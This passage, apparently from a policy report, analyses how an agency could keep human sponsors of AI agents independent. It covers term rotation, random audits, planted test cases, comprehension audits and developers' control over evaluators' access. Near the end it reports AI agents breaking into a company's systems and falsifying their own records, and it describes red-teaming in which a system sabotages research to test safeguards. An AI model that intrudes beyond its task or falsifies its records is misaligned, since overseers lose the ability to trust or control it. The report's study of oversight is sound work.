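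Changing the whole audit firm has a weaker record. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that the quality of Italian companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a compulsory change of audit firm than in later years, even though the new firms spent 17% more hours than normal on the first audit. The new firms also charged 16% less for that audit, but later raised their fees by more than the discount.

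If a new sponsor also needed 17% more time, reading 200 proposals would take 1,872 hours instead of 1,600. With only 1,600 hours, the new sponsor could read about 171 of them with the usual care and would have to skim or delay the other 29.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, studied listed companies in Italy from 1985 to 2004, when audit firms served three-year terms that clients could renew twice. Auditors insisted on the most cautious accounting in the third term, when their contracts could not be renewed again. Of the sanctions that the stock-market regulator imposed on audit partners between 1992 and 2004, 58% concerned the first three years with a client.

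Both findings seem to favour a single fixed term, but Horton and colleagues point out that the results on caution can't separate the effect of no longer facing renewal from the benefit of experience. Auditors in their third term had also spent six years getting to know the client, while those in their first term were beginners. If experience explains the results, a single three-year term would keep the agency's sponsors permanently in the weakest part of the cycle.

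### Loss of knowledge at handover

The best term length depends on how quickly sponsors learn and whether they later become lenient. The invented figures below show how many of an agent's 20 serious defects a sponsor catches in each year of service.

| Year in post | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience keeps its value | 10 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Familiarity sets in after year three | 10 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

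With three-year terms, the agency's 12 sponsors catch an average of 160 of the 240 defects a year in either case. Six-year terms raise the average to 176 if experience keeps its value, but lower it to 152 if familiarity sets in. The American results show little decline within five years, which is a reason to prefer terms of about five years to three-year terms. An agency could check this by comparing how many defects its sponsors catch in different years of service.

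Staggering the handovers prevents a sharp drop in the number of defects caught. If the agency replaced all 12 sponsors at once, the new sponsors would catch 120 defects in their first year, 168 in their second and 192 in their third. If it replaced four a year, the 12 sponsors would catch 160 every year. The average is the same, but newcomers would always have eight colleagues with more experience to ask.

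An overlap between the old and new sponsor also preserves knowledge. Gipper and colleagues found signs that at large, complex clients the incoming partner "shadows" the outgoing one before taking over. Unlike new partners at smaller clients, these partners did not need extra hours in their first year. A three-month overlap for four new sponsors a year would cost the agency $60,000, or about 8% of its spending on sponsors' pay.

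The successor may also pick up the predecessor's habits during the overlap. A sponsor who has stopped questioning small pilot studies will probably tell the successor that they are normal for this agent. The successor should therefore re-read the 20 old proposals and write down any doubts before the overlap begins.

### How many people rotation needs

Time away makes rotation expensive in people. If sponsors serve three years and then stay away for two, each person is available for three years in every five. The agency therefore needs:

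12 posts × 5/3 = 20 people

If an employment ban excludes 40% of the qualified candidates, only 60% remain. The agency must then find 20 ÷ 0.6 = 33.3, or 34 qualified people, to fill 12 posts. The number changes a good deal with the rule:

| Rule | People needed for 12 posts | Qualified candidates needed if the ban excludes 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Three years in, two out | 20 | 34 |
| Six years in, two out | 16 | 27 |
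| Five years in, five out, as for American audit partners | 24 | 40 |
| Sponsors swap agents every three years, with no time away | 12 | 20 |

Suppose the agency can find only 25 qualified people. The ban excludes ten of them, leaving 15, but a rotation of three years in and two out requires 20. If the agency keeps the ban, it can lengthen the term to eight years or cut the time away to nine months. If it keeps the rotation rule, it has to readmit five of the people the ban excluded. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but the agency doesn't have enough people to follow both, so the designers will feel pressure to weaken one of them.

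Brundage and colleagues list rapidly increasing the number of auditors among the most urgent challenges for AI auditing, so this kind of shortage is realistic. Lengthening the term is probably a better concession than relaxing the ban. Going from three years to six requires seven fewer candidates, and the evidence that quality falls within five or six years is weak. Relaxing the ban would let in people with a known financial reason to please the developer.

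Swapping agents among the existing sponsors is the cheapest option because it requires no new sponsors. Each agent would get a new reviewer, but all 12 agents come from one developer, so the sponsors would keep dealing with the same company. They might also be lenient about one another's past decisions if each expects a colleague to take over their own agent next.

Shortening the time away carries a different risk, because a sponsor who can return soon may try to stay on good terms with the developer. In China, where audit partners can return to a client after two years away, *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that partners were more likely to return to clients that had faced larger corrections to their accounts just before the two years ended. Returning partners also tended to treat these clients more favourably, judging by how often they attached reservations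 to the accounts.

A permanent bar on returning would avoid this, but it would use up candidates quickly. Filling 12 posts for 15 years, with three-year terms, would take 60 people, or 100 qualified candidates if the ban still excluded 40% of them. The rule committee could instead decide who returns, or returning sponsors could be drawn by lot along with everyone else. Either safeguard would need fewer candidates.

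### Where rotation fails

Rotation does harm if the developer names the successors. As before, an even mix of careful and lenient sponsors catches 180 defects a year. If four posts come up each year and the developer fills them all with lenient sponsors, the total falls to about 160 after the first round, 140 after the second and 120 after the third. The developer doesn't need to dismiss any careful sponsors, because they leave when their terms end. An agency that can't take appointments away from the developer may be better off letting its careful sponsors stay.

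The departing sponsor shouldn't choose the successor either, because people tend to recommend friends. CUHK Business School reports that close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors raise doubts about whether rotation works in China.

When there are only a few firms to choose from, rotation can mean that they take over one another's clients. McKeon (2019), in *Auditor Changes and Audit Fees in Italy*, counted 11 changes of auditor among 100 Italian companies between 2016 and 2017, seven of them at the nine-year limit. Three large firms, PwC, EY and KPMG, took over eight of the 11 contracts. If two contractors supplied all the agency's sponsors, each would repeatedly inherit the other's agents. A contractor that exposed its rival's mistakes could expect the rival to do the same at the next change.

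Rotation could also do the most good in a small market. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta describe a theoretical model by Gietzmann and Sen (2002) in which compulsory rotation of audit firms is worth its cost only where a few clients are very important to the auditor. Sponsors of AI systems may well depend on a few developers. The agency could get some of the benefit of rotation by hiring sponsors individually instead of through contractors.

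Rotation removes the hope of renewal, but every sponsor then knows when their pay will stop and they will need another job. The developer may be the employer who most values their knowledge of its agent. In the earlier example, the hope of such a job added $30,000 to the expected cost of objecting, and a fixed term does not reduce this. An employment ban can, but three-year terms make the ban more expensive. If four sponsors leave each year instead of three, half pay during a one-year ban costs $120,000 a year instead of $90,000. Borrowing sponsors from other departments that promise to take them back would avoid much of this problem.

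Rotation regularly brings in new sponsors, who also depend on the developer to explain the system. An auditor who takes over a client can expect the business to work much as it did the year before, but an AI system may change several times within a sponsor's term. Brundage and colleagues warn that the findings of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or the software around it. If the developer replaces the model behind an agent halfway through a three-year term, some of what the sponsor has learned no longer applies, and they need the developer's help again.

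Frequent changes to the agent weaken the case for long terms, because a sponsor's experience with older versions becomes less useful. They also make it more important for the agency to keep its own record of every defect, objection and outcome, along with the version of the agent involved. A new sponsor can then compare the developer's account of the agent with what earlier sponsors found. The agency should also avoid replacing the sponsor and the model in the same month, so that someone who knows how the agent used to behave can notice what has changed.

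## Auditing sponsors' decisions at random and testing them

A sponsor who owns no shares in the developer and has one year left to serve can still forward a defective proposal, and nobody will notice unless someone else reads it. Auditors can re-examine a random sample of sponsors' decisions. Sponsors can't tell in advance which decisions the auditors will check, so any decision could be caught, even though the institution pays to check only a few.

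No one seems to have tried random audits or tests on AI sponsors. The best evidence comes from audits of public spending in Indonesia and Brazil, where the misconduct was often theft or fraud, which are easier to prove than a sponsor's lenient reading of weak evidence.

### How a random audit works

1. The sponsor logs every decision and the reasons for it before the committee votes. The log also keeps the agent's original draft, the version of the agent and any changes the sponsor suggested.
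2. Each month, someone outside the agency draws a fixed share of each sponsor's decisions by lot, including returned proposals.
3. A reviewer reads each of these proposals without seeing the sponsor's name, verdict or reasons, and records a verdict.
4. The rule committee compares the two verdicts. If the reviewer found a serious defect that the sponsor let through, the sponsor can respond, and a second reviewer settles the matter.
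5. A confirmed finding brings a sanction that the agency has announced beforehand.

The draw has to come after the decision, because sponsors who knew which proposals would be checked could be careful with only those. The draw should also be public. Brazil uses the machinery of a popular national lottery to pick which municipalities to audit, and broadcasts the results on television (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018, *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*).

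In Brazil, a municipality that has been audited can't be drawn again until several more lotteries have passed (at times 12), so its mayor knows that another audit won't come for a while. An agency should avoid this weakness by drawing from all of a sponsor's new decisions every month, however recently it last audited that sponsor.

Including returned proposals helps hide the sponsor's verdict. If reviewers received only forwarded proposals, they would know a colleague had approved each one and might look for reasons to agree.

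Auditing 10% of the agency's 2,400 yearly proposals means re-reading 240 of them. At $300 each, the same as the sponsors' own reading, this costs $72,000 a year, a tenth of what the agency pays its sponsors.

### How large the sanction must be

Audits deter a sponsor who thinks only about money if:

chance of being caught × sanction > gain from letting defects through

Suppose the agency audits 10% of decisions and a reviewer who reads a defective proposal finds the defect half the time. Each bad approval then has a 5% chance of being caught:

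0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

A sponsor who forwards all 20 defective proposals in a year has to escape 20 times. The chance of being caught at least once is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

If leniency is worth $60,000 to the sponsor, as it was when the developer controlled renewal, the sanction has to exceed $60,000 ÷ 0.64, or about $94,000.

If the developer instead cares about only one proposal and the whole $60,000 depends on it, the sponsor takes the 5% risk only once. The sanction must then exceed $60,000 ÷ 0.05, or $1.2 million. Random audits therefore deter routine laxity far better than they deter a single large favour.

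| Decisions audited | Chance of being caught, 20 bad approvals | Sanction needed | Sanction needed if the gain depends on one decision | Yearly cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | $151,000 | $2.4 million | $36,000 |
| 10% | 64% | $94,000 | $1.2 million | $72,000 |
| 20% | 88% | $68,000 | $600,000 | $144,000 |
| 100% | Almost 100% | $60,000 | $120,000 | $720,000 |

Few people could pay a $94,000 fine out of a $60,000 salary, but losing the job can cost a sponsor more than that. The sponsor in the earlier example would lose $240,000 in future fees, or $60,000 if they could quickly find a job paying $45,000. A sponsor who could get the other job gains only $15,000 from leniency, so a 64% chance of losing $60,000 is still enough to deter them.

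The threat of dismissal weakens near the end of a fixed term. A sponsor with six months left has only $30,000 in fees to lose. If the term can't be renewed, the remaining temptation might be a job with the developer, which this report earlier estimated adds $30,000 to the expected cost of objecting. Ten bad approvals in those six months carry a 40% chance of being caught, so the sanction must exceed $75,000 to outweigh the prospect of the job. The agency could cover the other $45,000 by holding back $9,000 of pay a year over a five-year term and releasing it after the last audit.

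Audits can also catch sponsors who make honest mistakes. A careful sponsor who misses two of the 20 defects has about a 10% chance of being caught each year, and good candidates may refuse a job with that risk of dismissal. The agency could wait for two findings in the same year before acting. The careful sponsor's risk would then fall to 0.25%, while a sponsor who forwards everything would still have a 26% chance of being caught twice. The sanction would have to rise to about $227,000, just under the $240,000 in future fees.

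### Always auditing high-stakes decisions

Auditing more decisions at random is an expensive way to prevent a single favour. Even if the agency re-read all 2,400 proposals, its reviewers would miss half the defects, so the sanction would have to exceed $120,000 to deter the favour.

It is cheaper to pick out the most important proposals and have two reviewers read each one separately. If each finds half the defects and their mistakes are unrelated, together they find 75%, and the sanction needed for a single favour falls to $80,000. With five such proposals per agent each year, the agency would pay for 120 extra readings, or $36,000. The reviewers should finish before the rule takes effect, because punishing the sponsor afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

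The committee has to define "high-stakes" in advance, for example by the number of people a rule affects. If the sponsor or the developer defined it, they could label an important proposal as routine. The developer might also split one large change into several small ones, so the committee should count related proposals together.

A random sample is still necessary, because the most important proposals may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) recommends a similar mixture for auditing research teams at AI companies. Auditors would choose much of the work because it is important or shows warning signs, but they would select some at random and report the two groups separately. They could not cancel a randomly selected audit.

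### The Indonesian road experiment

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested the threat of an audit in 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface a road with government money. Such projects normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. After the villages had received their allocations but before building began, he arranged for 283 of them, selected at random by subdistrict, to be told that they would certainly be audited.

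Olken measured theft without relying on the auditors. A team of engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, and checked local prices and wages. He then compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent. He also built four short test roads to find out how much material normally disappears without any theft.

In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of the money spent on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. Most of Olken's estimates of the reduction are between eight and nine percentage points, although one method gives a statistically insignificant estimate of only 4.8 points. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce the losses, since the engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages already visited during construction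 did no better than those still waiting for a visit.

Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when villages were certain to be audited. The auditors found faults in 90% of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, that didn't prove theft. Prosecutions were rare. The main penalty was public embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Olken estimates that the missing share fell to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years.

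An agency could make the same mistake by checking only whether sponsors filled in their logs. A facilitator's paperwork may be perfect, so the reviewer has to read the proposal itself.

Audits may also shift favours to areas that auditors don't check. In the audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, against an overall rate of 30%. Olken suspects that officials were replacing one kind of corruption with another, but he can't rule out that they hired relatives to get better work. A sponsor who expects an audit might likewise stop forwarding bad proposals and instead advise the developer by phone on how to hide the proposals' weaknesses.

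Other people may also become less watchful. Olken separately invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and found little effect on average. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) re-examined the experiment and found that greater participation reduced missing spending, but only in villages without an audit. If the same happens in the agency, committee members who know about the audits may read proposals less carefully, and the audits would not make up for this because they cover only 10% of proposals.

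### Brazil's audit lotteries

Zamboni and Litschig worked with Brazil's federal audit agency to test a smaller increase in risk. In 2009 the agency announced that it would audit 30 out of 120 randomly chosen municipalities a year later. This raised their yearly audit risk from about 5% to about 25%. The share of local purchasing decisions with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. The researchers couldn't check whether officials had moved the corruption to money from other sources or waited until the extra risk had passed.

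The same threat made no detectable difference to local health services, although patients reported absent doctors and clinics closed during opening hours. Zamboni and Litschig suggest two reasons. Officials can go to prison for rigging a purchase but can at most lose their jobs for neglecting a clinic. Officials must also document every step of a purchase, whereas clinic staff can deny that a clinic was closed.

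A sponsor's lenient judgement is more like the clinic case than the purchase case, because people can disagree about whether a pilot study was large enough. A sponsor who wrote nothing down can also say later that they had considered it. Sponsors should therefore have to answer specific questions in the log, such as how many people the study covered and why that was enough.

The fall in corruption came mostly from purchases where officials had discretion over which suppliers could compete. Corruption in open auctions was lower to begin with and did not change. The extra risk of an audit also had no effect on a cash-transfer programme in which most families and officials already followed the rules, perhaps because neighbours could see who was cheating. An agency should likewise spend its reviewers' time on matters of judgement, since the committee can spot a missing document itself.

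Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities facing their first audit with others that an earlier lottery had selected for audit. Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities with a past audit, and legal action against corruption was 20% more likely there. Using a model fitted to the data, they attribute 72% of the reduction to mayors' fear of legal consequences. Past audits did not reduce ordinary mismanagement.

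The risk of being audited in any single lottery averaged 1.3%, but over a mayor's term it built up to between 8.6% and 26.4%, depending on the state. A sponsor's risk builds up in much the same way over 20 bad approvals. News of audits nearby also reduced corruption. In places with local media, each additional audited neighbour reduced a municipality's corruption by 7.5%. An agency could get some of this benefit by telling all 12 sponsors about every confirmed finding.

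A sanction has to reach the person who made the decision. Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that senior officials in Brazil stayed in office even after auditors found strong evidence of corruption. If the agency's purchasing manager can overrule a dismissal, sponsors will soon learn to ignore the audits.

The American board that oversees company auditors also inspects their past audits, and it chooses many of them because they look risky. This helps it find bad audits but makes the effect of inspection harder to measure, because the inspected audits differed from the rest to begin with. The lotteries in Indonesia and Brazil are therefore a better guide to what random audits can achieve.

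### Planted test cases

A planted test case is a deliberately defective proposal that the institution sends to a sponsor to see whether the sponsor catches the defect. Its advantage over an audit is that the institution already knows the right answer.

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes a test of this kind by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Its staff invented a company and a device for healing wounds after surgery, then wrote a vague plan for testing it on women. They forged a researcher's CV and medical licence and sent the plan to three commercial ethics boards, which decide whether experiments on people may go ahead.

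Two of the boards asked questions that GAO's staff couldn't answer. An employee of one called the plan "junk", and a member of the other said it was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board, which ProPublica identified as Coast IRB in Colorado, asked for minor edits and approved the plan unanimously. GAO had falsely told Coast that the device already had federal clearance, a claim the board could have disproved by searching a public database. Coast later admitted that it had been wrong to think its members' professional credentials would protect the system.

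GAO's test revealed a serious weakness at one board, and the boards' different reactions to the same plan are more informative than their approval rates on different plans would have been. But GAO chose boards with light paperwork requirements, so one failure in three is not a reliable estimate of how common such failures are. The test also doesn't show that money was the cause, because the two boards that rejected the plan were commercial as well.

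In another part of the investigation, GAO created a fake ethics board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the board a plan involving invasive surgery, and five others asked about its services. The federal government had listed the fake board in its online directory without checking whether it existed. A public list of qualified sponsors would need better checks.

The agency could send each sponsor five planted test cases a year. A sponsor who forwards everything would miss all five. For the others, a threshold of two misses separates lenient sponsors from careful ones fairly well:

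| Sponsor | Share of defects caught | Chance of missing two or more of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 2% |
| Lenient | 50% | 81% |

Reading the 60 cases would cost $18,000 in sponsors' time, in addition to the work of writing them. Someone other than the developer should write them, because the developer could warn its favourite sponsors or make the defects too easy to find. The cases should include weak studies as well as wrong totals, because sponsors' ties to the developer matter most in questions of judgement. The committee's secretary has to know which proposals are planted so that none becomes a rule.

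A sponsor in close contact with the developer could identify a planted proposal by asking whether the developer's agent wrote it. The agency can make this harder by adding one defect to a genuine proposal before the sponsor sees it. A sponsor may also be lenient only when the developer particularly wants a proposal accepted, so some planted cases should concern rules that matter to the developer's business.

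AI researchers have suggested something similar for automated checks. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage the company's research and checks whether its safeguards detect the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this mainly tests automated safeguards and does not measure how well the people involved understand the work.

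### Comparing approval rates

Approval rates are the cheapest evidence, because the agency already has them. Suppose a sponsor with ties to the developer approves 194 of 200 proposals, and one without ties approves 180 of 200. The usual test divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance:

z = (0.97 − 0.90) ÷ √(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 200 + 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 200) ≈ 2.9

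If the two sponsors were equally likely to approve a proposal, a gap this large would arise by chance about four times in 1,000. But the gap is little evidence against the first sponsor unless the agency assigned the proposals at random. The first sponsor's agent may have produced six defective proposals that year instead of 20, in which case 194 was the right number to approve.

Searching for gaps also creates false alarms. Twelve sponsors make 66 pairs, so even if they were all equally strict, a gap of this size would appear between some pair about once every four years. And a real gap between two sponsors doesn't show that the financial tie caused it, because one of them may be lenient by temperament. To learn about the effect of ties in general, the agency would have to compare several tied sponsors with several untied ones and allow for differences within each group.

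Assigning every proposal by lot would make the rates comparable, but each sponsor would lose the benefit of knowing one agent well. Instead, the agency could have a second sponsor also review a random 20 of each agent's 200 proposals, without telling either sponsor what the other decided. Cornaggia and colleagues' study of credit analysts had a similar advantage, because two rating agencies had rated the same companies. If tied sponsors approve proposals that untied colleagues return, and the reverse rarely happens, the quality of the agents can't explain the difference.

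### Disputed answers, tied reviewers and objections for show

Careful reviewers will sometimes disagree about whether a defect is serious, and a sponsor can fairly contest a sanction that rests on one reviewer's opinion. The agency could require two reviewers to find the same defect independently. But if each reviewer finds half the defects, both will find only a quarter of them. With 10% of decisions audited, the sanction then has to rise from $94,000 to $151,000.

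Disputed cases can still be useful evidence when the agency looks at them together. Suppose reviewers split on 20 of a sponsor's decisions, and sponsors with no ties to the developer side with it about half the time on the same proposals. An impartial sponsor would have only a 0.6% chance of siding with the developer 16 or more times. This pattern can justify moving the sponsor to other work even if no single decision is provably wrong. It can also reveal a bias that the sponsor isn't aware of, which the threat of a fine probably wouldn't correct.

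The reviewers may also have conflicts of interest, such as hoping to work for the developer. If this leads them to find only a tenth of the defects they read, the chance of catching a sponsor who forwards all 20 falls to 18%, and the sanction needed rises to about $330,000.

Brazil's auditors are hired through a competitive exam, earn good salaries and work in teams that spend only a week or two in each municipality. Avis and colleagues think this makes the auditors less likely to be corrupt. The agency should screen its reviewers for the same ties as its sponsors. It can also plant test cases among the decisions they review to measure what share of defects they find, instead of assuming it is half. In Gujarat, the colleges' re-checks similarly exposed readings that auditors had misreported.

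Sponsors can also raise objections just to look careful. A sponsor who knows that the agency watches approval rates could return 20 sound proposals over trivial wording and forward the 20 defective ones. The approval rate would be 180 out of 200, the same as a careful sponsor's. Blind review exposes this when the reviewer finds nothing seriously wrong with the returned proposals, but an audit of 10% of decisions would include only about two of them each year. Planting a few proposals that several experts agree are sound would reveal the habit sooner.

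Punishing only bad approvals encourages sponsors to reject sound proposals. A nervous sponsor who returned all 200 proposals would never be punished, but the committee would lose 180 sound ones. The agency should also count unjustified objections as findings, with a milder sanction so that sponsors are not afraid to object.

### Auditing whether sponsors understand what they approve

A sponsor can make the right decision about a proposal without understanding it, for example by copying an AI system's summary or guessing that the proposal is sound. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test understanding directly. They have in mind research staff at the leading AI companies, where AI systems now write most of the new code.

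An auditor would study a piece of work in advance, then call in the people responsible for it at short notice and question them for up to 90 minutes. They could use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer questions. They would have to explain how the work was designed, what it does and how it fails, but not AI model behavior that experts can't explain either. Because they might have crammed for the meeting, the auditor would look for evidence that they had understood the work when they approved it.

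The result would be a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, with a right of appeal to a review board. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until its staff had filled the gap. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

To show why such checks might be needed, Bodkin and colleagues measured how people reviewed changes to public AI software projects. Among ordinary contributors' changes with no detected AI use, the share formally reviewed by another person stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026, but the number of comments per line of code fell by more than half. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, although some of the code may have needed fewer comments. A sponsor's signature could become similarly poor evidence of careful review if agents' proposals grew longer and sponsors had no more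 time to read them.

Bodkin and colleagues also calculate how many randomly chosen audits are needed to find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A sponsor who understands only three-quarters of the proposals they forward would probably fail at least one of nine random audits. Rarer gaps in understanding would take much longer to find, so the agency would have to look for warning signs, such as proposals forwarded within minutes of being received.

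The method would need adapting for sponsors. In a research team, it is enough that at least one member can answer any given question, but a sponsor signs alone and should be able to answer all the important ones. Bodkin and colleagues also oppose disciplining individuals who fail, partly to reduce the temptation to cheat. The agency could follow them by holding a proposal until its sponsor can explain it, and reserve personal sanctions for defects found in random audits.

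No one has yet piloted comprehension audits. They seem better suited to catching careless sponsors than biased ones, because a biased sponsor may know exactly where a proposal is weak and forward it anyway. An examiner should therefore ask the sponsor what the best argument against the proposal is and why they didn't raise it with the committee, then compare the answers with the reasons in the log.

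## When the developer controls what the sponsor can see and say

Sponsors will depend on the developer for information even if their agency pays them itself, bars them from joining the developer, replaces them every five years and audits their decisions. The developer may be the only one who knows why an agent's recommendations changed last month, or which faults other customers have found. It may also insist on approving what sponsors repeat to other people. A developer with this control doesn't need to pay anyone to make the job harder for a sponsor who objects.

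Random audits don't solve the problem, because the reviewer usually works from the same file as the sponsor. If the developer withheld the log that would have revealed a defect, both will probably miss it. Rotating sponsors can make things worse, since a new sponsor has more to ask the developer.

No one seems to have studied this dependence among AI sponsors. The closest case is the independent evaluators who test AI models with the developers' permission, and whose working terms were publicly disputed in 2026. Most of the evidence is testimony and published terms, so we can learn more from it about where the pressure comes from than about how much it changes evaluators' findings.

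### How limited access makes sponsors cautious

A developer can limit what a sponsor sees, for example by sending summaries instead of an agent's logs. Suppose an agent's proposals contain 20 serious defects a year, ten visible in the text and ten only in the logs. A careful sponsor catches all 20 with the logs and ten without them. If the developer withholds the logs from every sponsor, the agency catches 120 of its 240 defects, the same number as when the developer filled every post with lenient people.

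Delays by the developer also do harm. An agent that makes 200 proposals a year makes about four a week. If the developer takes three weeks to answer a question about each one, about 12 proposals are waiting at any time, and the agency's managers may blame the sponsor for the backlog.

The developer can also withdraw informal help. A sponsor who can call an engineer might need 8 hours for each proposal, but 12 if they have to work everything out alone. At that pace, they could get through only 133 of the 200 proposals in a 1,600-hour year.

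Even an honest sponsor can become cautious when objecting puts their access at risk. Suppose there are 20 defects to catch over a year, and the sponsor expects to lose access to the logs for the rest of the year if they raise an awkward objection in January. If they keep quiet, they let one defect through but can still catch the other 19. If they object, they may catch only about ten. The same reasoning makes keeping quiet seem responsible each time, so the sponsor could keep full access all year and never use it to object. This can happen without any threat, because the sponsor will notice if the developer's replies slow down after every difficult question.

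Some evaluators describe similar pressure. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who said evaluators worry about whether the companies will let them back in, asks what they are "avoiding saying" to keep their access and contracts.

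Evaluators also complain about time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with the Astra model before release. The voluntary AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then received only four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

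Some companies have withdrawn access altogether. The journalist Lucas Mearian described a 2024 open letter in which researchers said that AI companies had suspended researchers' accounts. The letter argued that fear of being suspended without a chance to appeal discouraged independent evaluation. Stanford HAI, a research institute, says that more than 350 people signed it.

None of these accounts identifies a finding that an evaluator left out. Outsiders would struggle to spot such an omission because the evidence would be inside the company. The terms of one 2026 investigation give more detail.

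### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

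| Subject | What METR and OpenAI agreed or did |
|---|---|
| Payment | None, but METR used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models |
| Questions | Seven, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Outside the scope | OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem |
| Data | OpenAI supplied it, including more on request; METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly |
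| Staff | METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Publication | METR could describe the scope and terms; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

OpenAI supplied better data as the work went on. On its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which are records of what an agent did and reasoned. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in. In its second draft, METR pointed out the gaps in this data, and OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts that covered most of the relevant agents. METR praised this openness, but nothing in the terms it describes guaranteed the third visit. The episode also shows why sponsors should record what they haven't seen, because a written list of gaps gives the developer something specific to fix.

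METR still could not run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had shut the model down after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data. This investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

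METR even depended on an OpenAI model to help read the evidence. The transcripts were so long that the team gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. A sponsor takes a similar risk by using the developer's AI system to summarise their agent's logs.

Using its right to redact, OpenAI allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. To protect itself, METR stated on the first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. If the two had disagreed about a serious redaction, METR could have used that statement to tell readers.

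OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. In a footnote, METR says its work relies on good relationships with companies. It worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and says this concern affected its judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting the report. METR still stands by its conclusions.

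METR's report found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had faked parts of their own records. Dependence on access therefore did not stop METR from publishing serious findings, but METR says that wanting to keep its access influenced how it presented them. An evaluator with less public standing, or a sponsor whose reports only a committee reads, might yield to that pressure more easily.

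METR is a useful case because it takes no fees from AI companies. CNBC (2026) reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months. The free credits for the investigation were worth about 3% of its 2024 contributions, so METR could probably have paid for them, but it could not have bought the transcripts from anyone else. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that free computing and work on unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with the companies.

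### The dismissals at OpenAI

Overseers also need people inside the company who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak says he was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni says he also worked on the incident.

The researchers and OpenAI disagree about the reason for the firings. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according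 to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the breach went "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

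The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Remaining employees who don't know what the three did can't easily tell which conversations are safe. Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak and worry about searches of their personal phones. If so, OpenAI's staff may help overseers less, even if the dismissals were justified.

### Embedded evaluators

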